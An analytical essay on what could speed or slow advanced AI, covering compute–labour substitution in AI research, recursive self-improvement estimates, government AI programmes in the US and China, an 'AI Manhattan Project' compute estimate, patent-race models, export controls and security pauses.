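Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, partly because economists made them under very different conditions. The ratio of labour to capital in their data typically varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many powers of ten. The estimates also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

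He also argues that substitution gets easier over time, because firms reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. Factories may need years or decades to do that, but fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a research programme in days or weeks.

Davidson's best reply is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, say those using at least 1% of a lab's compute, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress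 didn't slow down.

That last point counts against the strictest version of the objection, in which only large experiments matter. It is weaker evidence against milder versions, because labs hired many more researchers over the same decade and the extra labour may have made up for the missing experiments. Extra labour may not be able to do so indefinitely.

Davidson's other main argument is that a low ceiling is hard to believe. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a lab tomorrow, he thinks progress would surely go more than ten times faster, and probably more than 30 times. The researchers could stop failing experiments early, optimise every piece of software, and invent better approaches. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and his own reasoning about what abundant labour could do. But the two sides disagree about how much those things would help, and he admits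 that a sceptic could still accept a low ceiling.

He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and argues that compute would then have little effect in the early stages and would restrain an explosion only after labour had grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, however, compute already slows research considerably at 1,000 times the labour, where ρ = −0.2 gives only a third of the speed that ρ = 0 does, though even that tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10% to 40%, by which he means that better software multiplies effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

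### What labs' past choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They estimated how readily labs swap researchers for compute from how strongly labs responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Much of the data is rough. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Pay data comes from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's years as a nonprofit, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

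They estimated σ in two ways. The baseline version uses researchers and raw compute as inputs. The other uses researchers and near-frontier experiments, which require more compute as the largest models grow.

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
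| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

If σ is 2.58, thinking easily replaces compute, and a software explosion is at least possible. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ so much because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper and the frontier model needs a hundred times as much of it. An experiment at the frontier then costs ten times as much as before. Over the years in the data, labs spent a shrinking share of their research money on people and a growing share on the other input. If that input is raw compute, it was getting cheaper, and labs shifted money towards it as buyers do with a substitute. If it is large experiments, it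 was getting more expensive, and labs spent a growing share on it as buyers do when they can't replace it.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The baseline drops below 1 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out complements. The problem is worse in the experiments version, because research compute is always a third of training compute in the data. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. This largely explains the near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98). Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed much over time.

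The real ratio may also be very different from one-third. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its R&D compute in 2024, though the press report probably counted more kinds of work as training. If other R&D used most of the compute, labs were running many more experiments per frontier model than is assumed in the data. A record of how labs divide their compute between large experiments, small ones and research agents would help most, but no lab publishes one.

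### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked how much more productive AI research becomes when AI models improve, and how large that gain must be for progress to accelerate by itself. Whitfill and Wu are among the paper's nine authors.

Their basic condition adds together two effects. Past improvements make new ones harder or easier to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find the next improvement. Progress accelerates without more people or training compute if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new discoveries by more than 1% through both effects combined.

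Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index and found that, for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimated that the actual gain since coding agents appeared was about 9% a point. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold one. The loop was therefore well short of sustaining itself, but they found ample evidence that it had recently been getting stronger and didn't rule out an acceleration soon.

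The 9% is a back-of-the-envelope estimate that could be too high or too low. Engineers may overrate how much AI helps them. Coding is only part of research, and the paper lists labour, experiments, inference, training compute and data as possible bottlenecks in the loop even when coding gets much faster. AI could also get rapidly better at optimising AI research benchmarks but not at the broader work that would bring a named level of capability closer.

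Labs' own figures since then show a similar gap between activity and progress. Anthropic's code per engineer has risen 45-fold since 2024, but METR put the pace of progress at only about 1.9 times the previous year's. Code isn't a fair measure of research labour. If it were, these figures would match the bottom row of the CES table, where extra labour can never do more than double the speed. But a 1.9-fold gain also fits σ = 1 if AI had multiplied useful research labour by only 3.6. Both calculations hold compute fixed, although Anthropic's spending on it was growing fourfold a year.

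In early November, Anthropic had not yet claimed to have reached its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and OpenAI's agents still needed help with about two-thirds of research tasks lasting four to eight hours. Human work remains a bottleneck at both companies, and neither has yet seen how research proceeds without that bottleneck.

### When extra chips matter most

Extra chips add more to research effort as AI takes over the research. While people do the research, doubling a lab's experiment compute raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, from the same starting point as in the worked case. Once agents do all of it, doubling the lab's chips doubles both experiments and labour, so research effort doubles whatever σ is.

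After that point, the two views have very different implications for spending. If thought can't replace large experiments, experiments will remain scarce even when agents are plentiful. A lab would then put nearly every extra chip into experiments, and its progress would still depend on how fast it could buy more chips. Capital spending would matter for many years, and a slowdown in chip supply after 2027 would delay advanced AI even if the agents were excellent.

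If thought can replace experiments, and the returns to research are high enough, software progress becomes explosive on the chips a lab already has. More spending makes the explosion start sooner but matters much less once it has begun. Doubling the chips would at most halve the time the explosion takes. In Davidson's version, which lasts under a year, that saves less than six months, whereas it would save years if progress still depended on experiments.

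The 2026 estimates suggest that labs have not reached that point, so more chips still speed up research under either view. But a lab that expects an explosion has a particular reason to buy them early, because a large data centre takes about two years to build, and one ordered after the explosion began would open too late to affect it.

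## What governments do, and how much a national project could add

A government that expects a decisive advantage from advanced AI has tools that no company has. It can spend tax money, order suppliers to serve it first, and make rival companies share their chips. Governments have talked about using these tools more than they have used them, especially in the United States.

### American words and American money

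The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, approved the report. They wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", its highest priority, which makes suppliers fill those orders before any others.

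The commission proposed no specific funding, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, and it cannot make Congress act. A year later, an AGI programme was no longer among its public priorities, judging by the list in The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. One item, on the race with China in AI and other advanced technologies, was in a classified annex. The most ambitious public goal concerned quantum computing.

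On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: safeguards on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. None of the four concerns money, chips or construction. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

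Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) the same day. It requires federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work and keep America in the lead. Its head, the intelligence chief Jay Clayton, gave the strategic view when he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". But the force is not a research laboratory, and its first task is to write a report within 120 days, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* also reports Trump's support for building data centres quickly,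 which could matter more if it led to faster permits.

The hyperscalers' capex, by contrast, comes from their own cash flow, lenders and shareholders. In May 2026 the US government even asked Nvidia for 25% of the revenue from selling its H200 chip to China, as a condition of allowing the sales, according to iG's *Crise na Nvidia expõe dilema da China na corrida pelos chips* (2026).

### China's state support

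China's leaders have more direct control over money. A Communist Party commission set up in 2023 oversees science and technology, and its head, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, decides on large investments in fields such as AI, iG reports. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that China's leading AI developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. The legislators have reason to stress this support because they are arguing for an American response. A state fund that buys shares in a lab may also expect a profit, so not all of the money is necessarily a subsidy.

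Modest sums can make a large difference at these labs. Z.ai spent less than $200 million on compute in the first half of 2025, and Amazon now spends more than that on capital investment in a day.

Chips are a much harder problem. Wilson (2026), in *Socialist Planning Beat the Tech Blockade*, a commentary that favours Chinese planning, cites reports by the Financial Times, Reuters and the market-research firm IDC that show both progress and its limits:

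- Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips had fallen to about a third in the first half of 2026, from nearly all of it a few years earlier.
- About one in five of the Ascend 910C chips that SMIC made for Huawei worked in 2024, and nearly two in five by February 2025. The industry standard is about three in five.
- The government wants working chips by 2028 from a Chinese version of ASML's most advanced lithography machine. People close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

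China is further behind in memory. The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute by renting chips remotely and another fifth from smuggled ones. China's main spy agency has a team that helps companies acquire or smuggle chips, according to Buckley and Barnes in *China’s spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal*.

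China has also given up compute to help its chip makers, by in effect blocking imports of Nvidia's H200 so that companies will buy domestic chips. Nvidia had estimated Chinese demand at about 2 million H200s. Because an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, those chips would have provided more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. The policy may benefit China later, but for now it leaves Chinese labs with less compute.

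The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* covers China's bid to control AI technology from chips to models. According to UA.News' account of the report, *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, Huawei and Cambricon still trail Nvidia, and the gap in computing power remains significant. China's public money is therefore mostly helping it catch up. That money could help Chinese labs reach a given level of AI sooner, but it does much less to hasten when any lab in the world first reaches that level.

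### A national project, step by step

The most careful public estimate of what an American project could achieve is Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), written for Epoch AI. They considered a government-initiated project that pools private companies' AI resources and spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They assumed ample money and political support, and neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

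The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equal to about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA as a whole cost 0.8% at the peak of Apollo, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the larger figure, for three years:

1. **Hardware.** They assumed that 80% of the money, or $195 billion a year, goes on computing hardware.
2. **Speed.** A dollar spent on H100s bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and they assumed that this improves 30% a year. Three years of purchases come to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second, or about 17 million H100-equivalents.
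3. **Use.** They assumed that training reaches 40% of peak speed, but doubled the result because chips run twice as fast in a less precise number format.
4. **Time.** A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho then estimated the compute a second way, by assuming the country's chips were pooled. American companies already had AI hardware worth about $99 billion, after allowing for wear, and would buy about $230 billion more each year if Nvidia's sales stayed on trend. That comes to about 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho say these chips could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, but the assumptions in step 3 give 1.9 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 500 times as much compute as Grok 3, xAI's model of early 2025, and 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

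### The power estimate looks too low

Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. They thought a project could supply that much power, even at one site. Companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and turbines for 7.4 gigawatts would cost only about $8 billion.

Berg and Ho's power estimate is weak because they multiplied the chips' full power by the same 40% they used for computing speed. A chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws far more than 40% of its peak power, and Epoch AI assumes 71% in its model of a gigawatt site. Without the 40% factor, a site that can run every chip at full power would need 18.5 gigawatts. Colossus 2 suggests a similar figure, since it holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws close to a gigawatt, and at that rate 27 million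 would need about 18 gigawatts.

Newer chips will lower that somewhat, but the planned gas plants would no longer be enough. Berg and Ho also considered expanding a planned site at Homer City, Pennsylvania, from 4.5 gigawatts by taking power from nearby plants. Reaching 7.4 gigawatts would take about 6% of the state's generating capacity, and reaching 18 would take 28%. A project could spread the chips over several sites instead, but that would make the training run harder.

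### Where the two years come from

Berg and Ho conclude that the project would put training compute about two years ahead of schedule. At the recent growth rate of fourfold a year, two years of growth multiplies compute by 16. They estimate that combining companies' chips would by itself multiply the largest project's compute by four to five. The other rows in the table follow from their figures.

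| Source of the gain | Factor | Time gained at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling rivals' chips | 4–5× | 12–14 months |
| Using nearly all the chips for one run | 3–4× | 10–12 months |
| Spending $244 billion a year instead of $230 billion | 1.06× | about 2 weeks |

Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend nearly as much anyway, so new government money would add almost nothing. If the state instead spent $244 billion on top of private purchases, and suppliers could fill both sets of orders, compute would roughly double and the project would gain six months. Nearly all the rest of the gain from a national project depends on the government's legal power to decide who uses the chips.

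Using all the chips for one run also stops experiments and serving customers for 100 days. Getting training compute two years early brings capabilities forward by less than two years, because they also depend on better methods. Based on estimates by Whitfill and colleagues, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year when R&D compute grows fourfold. A training run 16 times larger, with no extra experiments, therefore equals about one year of normal progress. Pooling would help more over time, because it would also give researchers more compute for experiments.

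### Private spending has passed Apollo

Companies have since spent far more than Berg and Ho assumed the government would. The table uses the GDP implied by their figures, about $30.5 trillion. Accounting for GDP growth since 2025 would lower the 2026 shares slightly.

| Spending in one year | Amount at 2025 GDP or in 2026 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion | 0.4% |
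| NASA at the peak of Apollo | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Amazon's capex, 2026 guidance | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Four hyperscalers' capex, 2026 guidance | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |
| Most of that capex that could be for AI | $630–640 billion | 2.1% |

Some of this capital spending pays for data centres abroad, and some of the equipment is used for ordinary cloud computing. But spending on AI in the United States would still exceed NASA's peak share unless it made up less than about two-fifths of the figure in the last row. The comparison is also limited because companies expect to earn their money back from customers, which the moon programme did not have.

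Chip deliveries are also ahead of schedule. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If that total tripled during 2025, about 13 million of them were delivered that year. If deliveries grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the total will reach about 53 million by the end of the year. Even if only half of those are in the United States, the country would have roughly Berg and Ho's 27 million a year ahead of their date, though some would not yet be installed.

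No one has used them for a run anywhere near 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, because they are split among many companies and uses. Commercial spending has already supplied most of what the state's money was meant to buy, so the main thing left for a national project to do is pool them.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* section of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the largest training cluster would grow about tenfold every two years. He also projected that the United States might eventually need a national consortium to build such a cluster.

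| Year | Forecast chips (H100-equivalents) | Forecast power | Forecast cost | Largest site built or expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | billions | Colossus 1, over 100,000 |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions | Colossus 2, 1.5 million |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions | Hyperion, 3.7 million in January |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | over $1 trillion | – |

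The forecast has held up well so far without a national consortium. It has been slightly low for 2026, although part of Colossus 2 is rented to Anthropic and may not work as a single training cluster. The 2028 forecast is still possible. If the record kept doubling every seven months after Hyperion, it would reach 10 million around November 2028. A site that large usually takes at least two years to build, so someone would have to start building it about now.

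His power forecast for 2030 is probably too high. He assumed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent for every year, but Colossus 2 needs only about two-thirds of that. If chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, a site with 100 million H100-equivalents would draw about 17 gigawatts in late 2030, not 100. That would still be many times more power than any site draws today.

Aschenbrenner also forecast worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. His 2026 figure was too low, since four companies alone could spend up to $640 billion on AI this year. He overestimated revenue, however. Extending OpenAI's early growth, he thought a company such as Google or Microsoft might reach $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Anthropic, a different kind of company but one that sells almost nothing except AI, had reached $46 billion.

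He argued that private investment on this scale has precedents. British railway companies invested about 40% of a year's GDP between 1841 and 1850, or around 4% a year, well above what the hyperscalers are spending now. He also noted that the United States borrowed more than 60% of GDP during the Second World War. A government that treated AI as a wartime emergency could therefore raise far more than Apollo's share of GDP. The limit would be what suppliers could sell it, since the world spent only $196 billion on AI chips in 2025.

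### What a state could still add

Pooling the leading labs' compute is the largest gain available. Epoch AI's middle estimates put the compute of the five leading American-owned labs at about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI has alone. Combining it would bring the largest project's compute forward by about 11 months if compute grows fourfold a year, slightly less than Berg and Ho estimated. The gain would come only once, and a voluntary accord on safety audits does not give the government the power to combine the labs' compute.

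The US government could use priority orders to move a data centre to the front of the queue for American-made turbines or electrical equipment. The Manhattan Project had its own top priority rating, and the government used the Defense Production Act, the law behind today's ratings, more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. Such orders would help less with memory and advanced chips, which are the scarcest inputs, because two of the three memory makers are South Korean and TSMC's advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan. Washington would have to persuade those companies or pay them.

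**Permits.** Aschenbrenner blames climate commitments and slow permitting for much of the difficulty of building in the United States. Faster approval costs the government little and could save companies a great deal, since servers cost money even while they sit idle without power. But faster federal approval would not remove local opposition or increase the supply of memory chips.

**Guarantees.** Broadcom's promise to cover lenders' losses helped Anthropic's first chip deal win an investment-grade rating. A government guarantee could do the same for much larger loans, and would cost taxpayers money only if borrowers defaulted. The multiyear contracts that the commission proposed would work similarly, because lenders would lend against the government's future payments. Neither would speed up building much while investors are willing to lend. If they stopped, the hyperscalers' capex might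 grow only as fast as their operating cash flow, and a guarantee could then prevent a serious slowdown.

### War, sequence and prices

Berg and Ho warn that the events most likely to prompt a national project could also cut off its chip supply. A war over Taiwan might make the government more determined, but it would also threaten TSMC's factories, which the government could not replace within a few years. The project would have to rely mainly on chips already in the country, which would make pooling them even more important.

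Labs also have to scale up training in steps. Before a very large run, they test their methods at smaller scales, and a failure at one scale can force them to go back. Berg and Ho suggest that this is part of why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a big site in 2026 allows a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 50 times larger, and it would have to start by late September to finish by the end of 2027. That leaves about ten months to test the scales in between.

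Training text could also run short. By the same post's estimates, the project's training run would ideally need about 2,800 trillion tokens, 28 times the 100 trillion that labs might collect. A project could use much of the compute for reinforcement learning instead, but nobody has tried that at anything like this scale.

Finally, the calculation leaves out the project's effect on prices. If its orders pushed chip prices up by 30%, as much as GPU rents rose in early 2026, $244 billion would buy what $188 billion buys now. The project would also get many of its chips by outbidding companies, so the country's total would rise by less than the project's share. The government could pay for new memory lines to increase supply, but lines it paid for today would produce their first chips around the end of 2028, a year after the training run was supposed to finish.

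## How rivalry speeds development, and how strategic treatment can slow it

A national project would replace the competition between labs, but that competition may be bringing advanced AI sooner. Economists study this question with models of a race to innovate. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models firms competing for a reward that goes only to the first to introduce an invention. Each firm spends money on research to raise its chance of success, and none knows in advance when success will come.

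In Loury's version, a firm pays for its research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated it to add a running cost that each firm pays until one wins. This is closer to the position of an AI lab, which pays for chips and staff as it goes.

### A race with one, two and four firms

Let V be the prize, r the yearly discount rate (how much less a reward is worth if it arrives a year later), and x what one firm spends each year. The spending buys a success rate h. At a rate of 0.5 a year, success takes two years on average. If a is the combined success rate of the firm's rivals, and the firm has no start-up cost, its expected profit is

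(V × h − x) ÷ (a + h + r)

The firm picks the x that makes this as large as possible. Suppose the prize is 1, the discount rate is 0.1, and h is the square root of x, so that four times the money doubles the success rate. With n identical firms, a equals (n − 1)h, and the best choice satisfies

[(n − 1)h + 0.1] × (1 − 2h) = h²

The expected wait until somebody succeeds is 1 ÷ (n × h) years.

| Firms | Each firm's yearly spending | Each firm's success rate | Expected wait |
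|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.232 | 4.3 years |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.359 | 1.4 years |
| 4 | 0.187 | 0.433 | 0.6 years |

Having more firms trying would shorten the wait even if each spent no more than a lone firm would. With two firms, the wait would then be 2.2 years. Rivalry cuts it to 1.4 years by making each firm spend more. Each does so because a firm that delays can lose the prize to a rival, whereas a lone firm would lose only some interest on it.

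Loury found instead that each firm invests less as the number of firms grows. With a single payment at the start and otherwise the same numbers, each firm invests 0.123 when there are two firms and 0.089 when there are four. But the expected wait for the invention still falls, from 1.4 years with two firms to 0.8 with four. So whether rivalry makes each firm spend more depends on how firms pay for research, but in both examples more rivals bring the invention sooner.

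### Where AI departs from the model

Several of the assumptions fail for AI. The table changes one at a time in the two-firm race.

| Change | Each firm's yearly spending | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.129 | 1.4 years |
| The two must share the chips a lone firm would have bought | 0.027, at the old chip price | 3.1 years |
| They always succeed at the same moment | 0.129, assumed unchanged | 2.8 years |
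| Half of each firm's progress also helps the other | 0.049 | 1.5 years |
| The loser gets half as much as the winner | 0.057 | 2.1 years |
| The loser loses as much as the winner gains | 0.424 | 0.8 years |

If the supply of chips is fixed, extra spending raises their price and rivals divide the chips one firm could have had. Two firms still do better than one in the table, but only because the square root gives small projects a higher return per chip than large ones. If the best models need a very large number of chips in one place, dividing the chips could lengthen the wait. In practice, the supply to frontier labs is less rigid, because they can outbid other users of AI chips.

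Labs use similar methods and chips, so an obstacle that stops one is likely to stop the others, but the model treats each firm's research success as independent. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If their successes were independent, the gaps would probably be larger, though ideas leaking between firms would also keep them close.

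When half of each firm's progress leaks to its rival, each firm spends about 60% less, because part of its spending would help the rival. The invention arrives only about six weeks later, because each firm also benefits from its rival's progress.

A consolation prize for second place removes much of the pressure to hurry. Each firm in the table then spends roughly what a lone firm would, even though the total reward has grown. The last row represents the strategic view, in which losing is as bad as winning is good. Each firm then spends more than three times as much, and the wait falls by 45%. If the firms' bidding raised chip prices, that gain would shrink. The model therefore supports a link between strategic belief and earlier AI but exaggerates its size.

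These models also make a simplification that Doraszelski (2003) calls memorylessness, in which what a firm learned from past research has no effect on its current chance of success. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, this means that no firm can pull ahead, so all compete hard until the end. When leads matter, a follower may drop out even if its chance is nearly as good as the leader's, unless it has some way to overtake the leader. AI labs keep their code, data and chips, so their leads do matter. They have also overtaken one another repeatedly, which keeps followers in the race. If AI that improves AI made a lead grow by itself, some followers might give up, and the leader would then feel less pressure to hurry.

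Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model of an AI race, but it concerns how much safety rivals give up. Each team can skimp on safety to improve its chance of finishing first, and the winner's AI is then more likely to cause a disaster. More teams and more hostility between them can both raise the risk. If the teams know each other's strength and consider losing as bad as a disaster, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, because if it took more, the team behind would gain by skimping and overtaking it. The model does not include time, so it cannot show whether a race brings AI forward, but it does explain why a lab might skip safety work that would have delayed it.

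### Export controls and the compute gap

A government that wants its own side to be first can also hold the other side back. The United States does this with export controls that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that print them.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that the site held 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, about as many as the world's largest site had two years earlier. A separate Epoch AI report puts its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's.

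| Date | Horinger, H100-equivalents | Largest site in the world | Horinger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 300,000 | 6% |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 760,000 | 5% |
| End of 2026 | 104,000 (estimate) | 1,500,000 | 7% |
| Early 2028 | 141,000 (forecast) | 3,700,000 (forecast) | 4% |

The difference comes from the chips rather than slow construction. Huawei's buildings take about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, much like a large American site. But Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 at New Carlisle, and it uses about three times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2.

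According to Epoch AI, Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Half of its 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, and about a third rely on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory supplies only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei had to rely on that memory alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

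China as a whole is not as far behind as these figures suggest, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, buy some legally and smuggle others. Including these chips, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or an eighth of the world's compute. The rest of the world would then have seven times as much, a gap equal to about 17 months of growth at fourfold a year. Amodei puts the American lead in models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so Chinese labs evidently make up some of the shortage through efficient methods and borrowed ideas.

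Loosening the export controls would quickly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would roughly double ChinaTalk's total. So far, China's own reluctance to import them has helped limit its computing power, as the controls are meant to do.

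This is good evidence that controls delay advanced AI in China. But they probably have little effect on when the first lab anywhere reaches a given level, and could even bring that date forward. In the race model, removing one of six equal firms lengthens the expected wait by only a month, and Chinese labs have less compute than the leading American ones. While memory is scarce, memory that would have gone into chips for China can also go into chips for American labs instead.

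### The reply that controls build a rival

Critics of the controls say that they push China to build its own supply, which American rules can't cut off. Events partly support this view. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share of Chinese AI chip sales could drop from 66% in 2024 to about 8% within a few years, as Chinese firms face pressure to meet up to 80% of demand. Tom's Hardware also reports that Chinese chip makers have delivered 1.65 million AI chips.

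The Chinese lab DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so together they would equal Horinger's capacity in August.

Epoch AI's projections do not support a Huawei executive's 2025 claim, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs. Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory should narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Nvidia's lead in total computing power should therefore shrink only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled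 in ten times China's domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

Critics of export controls may be right about the 2030s. Huawei plans to make up for its weaker chip-making by stacking layers of logic, and expects the first Ascend chip built this way in 2030. A second chip industry at full scale would add to the world's compute and make China a rival that could not be cut off from parts. But China would probably have wanted such an industry even without the controls, so they would account for only some of that later supply.

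### Secrecy and security as brakes

A lab that expects a decisive advantage also has to stop others from stealing it. The most valuable target is a model's weights, the values set during training, because anyone who has them can run the model. Protecting them takes time. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to make theft harder. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, has fixed over 18,000 internal weaknesses, and is replacing outside software with its own.

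Secrecy about methods has a less certain effect. It forces rivals to repeat one another's work, which slows the field, but it also lets each lab keep more of the benefit of its research, which encourages spending. In the two-firm example, stopping the leaks makes each firm spend more than twice as much and brings the invention forward slightly. That result depends on having few firms and no limit on chips. Secrecy also obstructs oversight. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees but withhold some of it to protect their intellectual property.

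Governments could slow development more directly by controlling which models companies may train or release. Amodei wants Congress to give the government that power and to require risk assessments and independent audits, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. He also proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Eleven weeks after his first essay on the subject, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

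How much such a wait slows a lab depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose each model makes research 20% faster than the last, a number invented for illustration. A lab would then lose 18 days of work at the old pace during a 90-day wait, and would lose time again with each new model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which would lose it about three days. A ban on release would let the lab use the model internally but would cut the revenue that pays for more chips, especially at Anthropic, which depends on its newest models.

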